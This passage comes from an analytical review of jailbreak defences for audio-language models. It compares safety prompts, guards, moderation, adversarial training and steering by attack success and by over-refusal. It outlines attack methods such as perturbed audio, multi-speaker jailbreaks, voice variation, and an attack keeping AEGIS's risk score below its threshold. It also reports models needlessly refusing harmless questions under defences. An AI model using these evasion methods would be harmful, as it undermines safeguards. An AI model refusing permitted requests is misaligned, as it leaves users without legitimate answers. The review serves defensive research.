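| Defence | Harmless requests refused | Average attack success | Explicit jailbreak wording | Best of 20 voices |
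|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.5% | 17.6% | 45.8% |
| Input guard | 30.7% | 16.5% | 0.4% | 44.1% |
| Safety prompt | 46.1% | 6.4% | 7.3% | 9.8% |

The average attack success also covers harmful requests made without a jailbreak. In the last column, the attacker tries 20 spoken versions of a request in different languages, accents and emotional tones.

On average, the guard added 1.7 points of over-refusal for every point of attack success it removed, compared with 1.6 for the prompt. It refused fewer harmless requests than the prompt mainly because it had a smaller effect overall. The study describes the guard as more precise, which is true for attacks with explicit jailbreak wording, since the guard almost eliminated them.

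The prompt made the models refuse more harmless requests, even though it tells them to answer such requests normally, including educational and fictional ones about sensitive topics. The models evidently didn't follow the two halves of the instruction equally well. Voxtral-Small's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 1% to 51%, while MiDashengLM's rose only from 5% to 14%. A vendor therefore can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will increase refusals by the same amount on another.

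Small differences between models are less reliable. Every model received the same 100 harmless recordings, so the guard should have blocked the same ones each time. But it added 17 refusals on some models, while Voxtral-Small refused only 14 requests in total with the guard on, so at least three requests must have been blocked or judged inconsistently.

The guard added only about 0.14 seconds per request. The prompt seemed to make responses faster, but this was partly because refusals are short, which doesn't help a user who wanted an answer.

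Safety prompts can also stop a model from answering harmless questions. Peng and colleagues tested three prompts and two output moderators, which check the model's answer before the user sees it. The table gives accuracy on their spoken multiple-choice questions about general knowledge.

| Defence | Accuracy | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, output moderation | 40.2% | 35.7% |
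| Azure, output moderation | 40.1% | 43.1% |
| JailbreakBench prompt | 38.1% | 43.7% |
| FigStep prompt | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| AdaShield prompt | 34.0% | 34.1% |

The reported accuracy loss of up to 6.3 percentage points under AdaShield is an average over 12 models, but DiVA fell from 36.0% to 9.7% and Qwen2-Audio from 44.2% to 25.3%. With four options, guessing would give about 25%. Unless DiVA's answers were worse than guesses, it gave valid answers to at most about four questions in ten. It was probably refusing elementary science questions, although the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish refusals from replies that don't choose an option.

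Stronger models coped better. AdaShield cut the average attack success on Gemini 2.0 from 61.7% to 20.7%, and accuracy fell by only 1.3 points.

### Moderating the answer

Peng and colleagues recommend output moderation because it barely reduces accuracy. Llama Guard lowered the average attack success rate by 18 points and accuracy by 0.1 points. When attacks that rely on repeated attempts still succeeded, they needed more than twice as many attempts on average.

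The multiple-choice test is a poor way to detect how moderation harms legitimate users, though. Models had to give only the correct choice, and a moderator is unlikely to block the answer "B". It would be more likely to block an answer to a nurse's question about lethal doses, a scene from a crime novel, or a transcript of a threatening voicemail. A fair test would run the answers to harmless but borderline questions through the moderator and count how many it blocks.

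Moderation has one advantage that doesn't depend on this test. It leaves the recording and the model unchanged, so any answer that passes is the one the user would have received without moderation. It therefore can't introduce an error such as the wrong day for Anna's dentist appointment. It affects users only by blocking answers and making them wait.

### Passing on only the transcript

A vendor can also transcribe the recording with a speech recogniser and give the language model only the text. Perturbations designed for the audio-language model's own encoder then cannot reach the model directly.

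Liao and colleagues tried this on Qwen2-Audio with the recogniser Whisper. The share of responses judged unsafe fell from 42.45% to 3.17% on SACRED-Bench, whose jailbreaks hide requests in conversations between several speakers. It barely changed on AJailBench, from 12.55% to 12.15%, and rose from 16.70% to 31.09% on two subsets of JALMBench. They don't explain the rise, but some harmful requests may have been easier to understand from a clean transcript than from the recordings.

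Replacing audio with a Whisper transcript removes everything except the spoken words, so the model can't tell whether a caller is crying, which instrument is playing or whether a smoke alarm is going off. Qwen2-Audio normally scores about as well on AIR-Bench's sound and music questions as on its speech questions, but with only a transcript it would have little basis for answering many of the sound and music ones. Over-refusal and word error rate (WER) don't measure this loss. Over-refusal on XSTest rose by only 1.4 points, one of the smallest increases in the comparison, and WER would probably show little damage because Whisper transcribes ordinary speech well.

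This loss hardly matters for a dictation service, but it removes much of the reason to use an audio-language model in a product sold on its ability to understand sound.

Researchers disagree on how well speech recognisers cope with altered audio. Peng and colleagues report that noise and changes of speed or pitch made accurate transcription impossible, so their moderators checked the answers without seeing the requests. But *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* reports an average word error rate of 1.9% when a large version of Whisper transcribed 160 edited clips. Peng and colleagues say only that their recogniser was basic, which may explain the difference. Optimised perturbations are also harder to transcribe correctly than ordinary edits. Those made by Gupta and colleagues changed Whisper's transcripts, and a defence based on transcripts would pass those changes on to the model.

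### Training the model to refuse

Adversarial training teaches a model to refuse perturbed harmful requests. In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Interspeech 2025), Alexos, Peri and colleagues alternated between two kinds of training. In one, they perturbed recordings of harmful requests to push the current model towards compliance, then trained it to refuse those recordings. In the other, they trained it to answer harmless spoken questions. They used about 4 hours of harmful speech and up to 150 hours of harmless speech.

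Under a white-box attack, the larger model gave safe responses to 71.2% of 66 harmful requests, compared with 48.5% after ordinary safety training. The smaller model reached 33.3% at best, up from 7.6%.

Those safety rates are probably too high, because the automatic judge detected only 65% of the responses that people had labelled unsafe. If it missed the same share for both versions of the larger model and raised no false alarms, the true rates would be about 56% and 21%, and adversarial training would still have helped considerably.

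Adding harmless training data made the larger model safer, raising its safety rate under attack from 18.2% with 25 hours of data to 60.6% with 50 and 71.2% with 150. For the smaller model, 50 hours worked best. Training for usefulness and training for safety therefore don't always conflict, though each figure appears to come from one training run.

The study provides little evidence of how the defence affects legitimate users. It reports how often responses were relevant, which rose from 83% to 86% on the larger model, but the evaluation set it describes contains only harmful requests. A model that refused every question could do well on such a test. The researchers had trained their models on LibriSpeech transcription, so they could easily have measured word error rate as well.

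Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, built a training method around this problem. They paired 700 harmful questions with harmless versions that keep most of the words, such as a question about teaching a dog to befriend cats instead of kill them. They then estimated a vector s, a change in the model's internal representation that makes it more likely to begin its response with "I", as in "I'm sorry". If h₀ is the original model's representation of a question, training moves the new model towards

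h₀ + s for harmful questions

h₀ − s for harmless questions

A penalty discourages large changes to the model's weights. The next table gives the results for Qwen2-Audio when it receives a spoken request and a written instruction together. "First-word training" teaches the model only which word to start with.

| Version | Harmful responses | Harmless questions refused | AIR-Bench speech score |
|---|---|---|---|
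| Original | 28.11% | 1.31% | 6.86 |
| First-word training | 2.63% | 10.11% | 6.83 |
| Reshaping | 5.94% | 2.06% | 6.83 |
| Reshaping without the penalty | 5.43% | 9.14% | 6.76 |

Reshaping raised over-refusal by an average of 0.88 percentage points across three Qwen models. The paired questions on their own helped limit over-refusal. In first-word training, it was 6.19 points higher on average when Yang and colleagues replaced the harmless version in each pair with an unrelated harmless question.

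The combined score subtracts the rise in over-refusal from the fall in harmful responses. This treats a refused harmless request as being as bad as a harmful answer, and assumes that harmful and harmless requests are equally common. Suppose instead that 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful and the table's rates apply. First-word training would prevent about 25 harmful answers and add about 870 refusals of harmless requests, while reshaping would prevent about 22 and add about 74. First-word training would therefore prevent about three more harmful answers than reshaping but add nearly 800 more refusals. Real customers would see fewer refusals, because most of their requests look less like harmful ones than the test questions do, but small differences in over-refusal still matter when nearly all requests are harmless.

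Yang and colleagues designed the method for plain harmful questions and warn that jailbreaks may still work. When Liao and colleagues retrained it on their own data and tested it on jailbreaks, it helped little on two benchmarks and performed worse than no defence on JALMBench. Over-refusal on XSTest rose by 11.33 points. The original paper may therefore have found little harm to legitimate users because of its easier harmless questions, its training data, or both.

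### What word error rate can't detect

First-word training and reshaping have the same AIR-Bench score, but one makes the model refuse five times as many harmless questions as the other. Word error rate (WER) on audiobook sentences doesn't measure these refusals either, so a defence could block every question about medicines or computer security without increasing it.

ALMGuard added few word errors in its original test but many refusals in the later retest. The two tests used different versions of the defence, so a single version may not have both effects. Studies of audio defences usually report only one of these measures, so it is hard to find both for the same defended model.

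Low over-refusal doesn't guarantee accurate transcripts either. A filter could make speech harder to recognise without making the model more cautious. The model might then answer every question but tell Anna the wrong day for her dentist appointment.

Both measures are therefore necessary, and a simple test could connect them. Researchers could ask the defended model to transcribe the spoken XSTest questions as well as answer them. Refusals to transcribe would show whether alarming words alone trigger the defence, and word errors in the remaining transcripts would show whether the defence damages the speech.

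### Steering every request towards refusal

Instead of retraining a model, a vendor can change its internal values as it writes an answer. SARSteer, the method from Lin and colleagues, begins with 100 harmful spoken requests. It runs each one with and without an added written sentence of refusal, and takes the average difference in the model's internal values as a steering vector v. It then uses 100 harmless requests to find the ten directions along which their internal values vary most, and removes those directions from v:

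v⊥ = v − UUᵀv

The columns of U are the ten directions. At each step of the answer, the model's internal value h becomes h + αv⊥, where α sets the strength.

Lin and colleagues derive the vector from text because vectors computed from speech backfired. Adding the average difference between harmless and harmful spoken requests raised attack success on their Figstep-audio test from 51.6% to 84.0%. They attribute the failures to the way audio-language models represent speech. A simpler explanation is that this vector makes a harmful request look harmless to the model, which would encourage it to answer, but that doesn't explain why a second speech vector, computed from refused and answered harmful requests, also backfired.

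SARSteer cut attack success on the same test to 10.8% and left Qwen2-Audio's AIR-Bench score slightly higher, at 7.53 compared with 7.43. To include over-refusal, Lin and colleagues use a balanced refusal rate:

balanced rate = ½ × (share of harmful requests refused + share of harmless requests answered)

The balanced rate rose from 70.20% to 79.95%, so the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This doesn't show that it refused fewer harmless requests, because the rate averages the results for both kinds. A balanced rate of 79.95% means that the model refused harmful requests 59.9 percentage points more often than harmless ones. If it refused all the harmful requests, it also refused 40.1% of the harmless ones, nearly twice the 21.6% it refused without a defence. If it refused fewer harmful requests, it refused fewer harmless ones too. The separate refusal rates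 are needed to determine how the defence affected harmless requests.

The mechanism gives the same reason to worry as ALMGuard's. If the model refuses when a weighted sum of its internal values, w·h, exceeds a threshold, steering changes that sum to

w·(h + αv⊥) = w·h + α(w·v⊥)

The second term is the same for every request, so it pushes the model towards refusal as strongly for a question about frozen programs as for one about bombs. Removing the harmless directions may protect other information about a request, but it doesn't weaken this push. Later layers can respond differently to the same push, but its uniform strength is consistent with the large rise in over-refusal when Liao and colleagues retested SARSteer.

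### Stepping in only when a request looks risky

AEGIS, Liao and colleagues' own defence, adds a detector that decides when to intervene. A small network reads the model's internal values in a middle layer and produces a risk score g between 0 and 1. If g exceeds a threshold, extra trained components called adapters change the values in later layers:

h ← h + α · g · B(A(h))

A and B are small matrices learned in training. The system raises α until the response meets a set criterion for refusal. Below the detector's threshold, the adapters stay off and the model behaves exactly as it did before, so it transcribes dictation just as well.

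Liao and colleagues trained AEGIS without examples from the benchmark being tested. In their most useful experiment, they removed the detector and left the adapters on for every request. The table compares AEGIS with and without the detector to two earlier defences on Qwen2-Audio.

| Defence | Unsafe, AJailBench | Unsafe, JALMBench | Unsafe, SACRED-Bench | Rise in over-refusal, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
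| None | 12.55% | 16.70% | 42.45% | 0 |
| Reshaping, retrained | 11.61% | 26.32% | 38.71% | 11.3 |
| SARSteer, retrained | 4.43% | 6.13% | 26.91% | 41.6 |
| AEGIS, always on | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 21.9 |
| AEGIS with detector | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 5.3 |

The detector avoided about three quarters of the added refusals with no clear loss of protection. On 250 questions, that would mean about 13 extra refusals instead of 55, which is far too large a difference to be chance. This is the strongest evidence for selective intervention, because the two versions differ mainly in whether they can leave a request alone. The comparison with reshaping and SARSteer is weaker evidence, since the retrained defences may again have been poorly tuned.

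With training examples from every benchmark, AEGIS reduced the average unsafe rate across six models from 17.9% to 0.4% but raised over-refusal by an average of 6.3 percentage points. The undefended models refused 16.9% of the XSTest questions on average, so over-refusal grew by more than a third, though Liao and colleagues call the increase marginal. Over-refusal rose from 10.8% to 21.2% on Gemma 4 E4B and from 3.2% to 10.9% on Voxtral-Small, but by only 2.4 points on Phi-4 and 0.5 on VITA-1.5.

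Protection also varied more when the test benchmark was left out of training. The average unsafe rate was then 2.6%, but Voxtral-Small still gave unsafe responses to 10.3% of AJailBench requests and 13.2% of JALMBench requests, each more than half its original rate.

Selective intervention depends on a detector that can tell attacks from legitimate requests. VoiceShield is also selective, but it added 13.6 points of over-refusal and missed most attacks that varied the voice. AEGIS may do better because it uses the model's own interpretation of the request instead of a separate classifier's. Its training also included harmless JailbreakBench requests, some of which are difficult to classify because they touch on sensitive subjects. The two defences were tested on different models and questions, so their over-refusal figures can't be compared directly.

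A detector also gives attackers a new target. Someone with access to the model could optimise a perturbation to encourage compliance while keeping g below the threshold, so the adapters would never switch on. This wouldn't work on the always-on version, whose adapters don't depend on g. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attacks aimed at the defence itself, and ALMGuard lost most of its protection on LLaMA-Omni when Jin and colleagues tried one. If such an attack worked on AEGIS, a vendor might have to lower the threshold, and more harmless questions would trigger a refusal.
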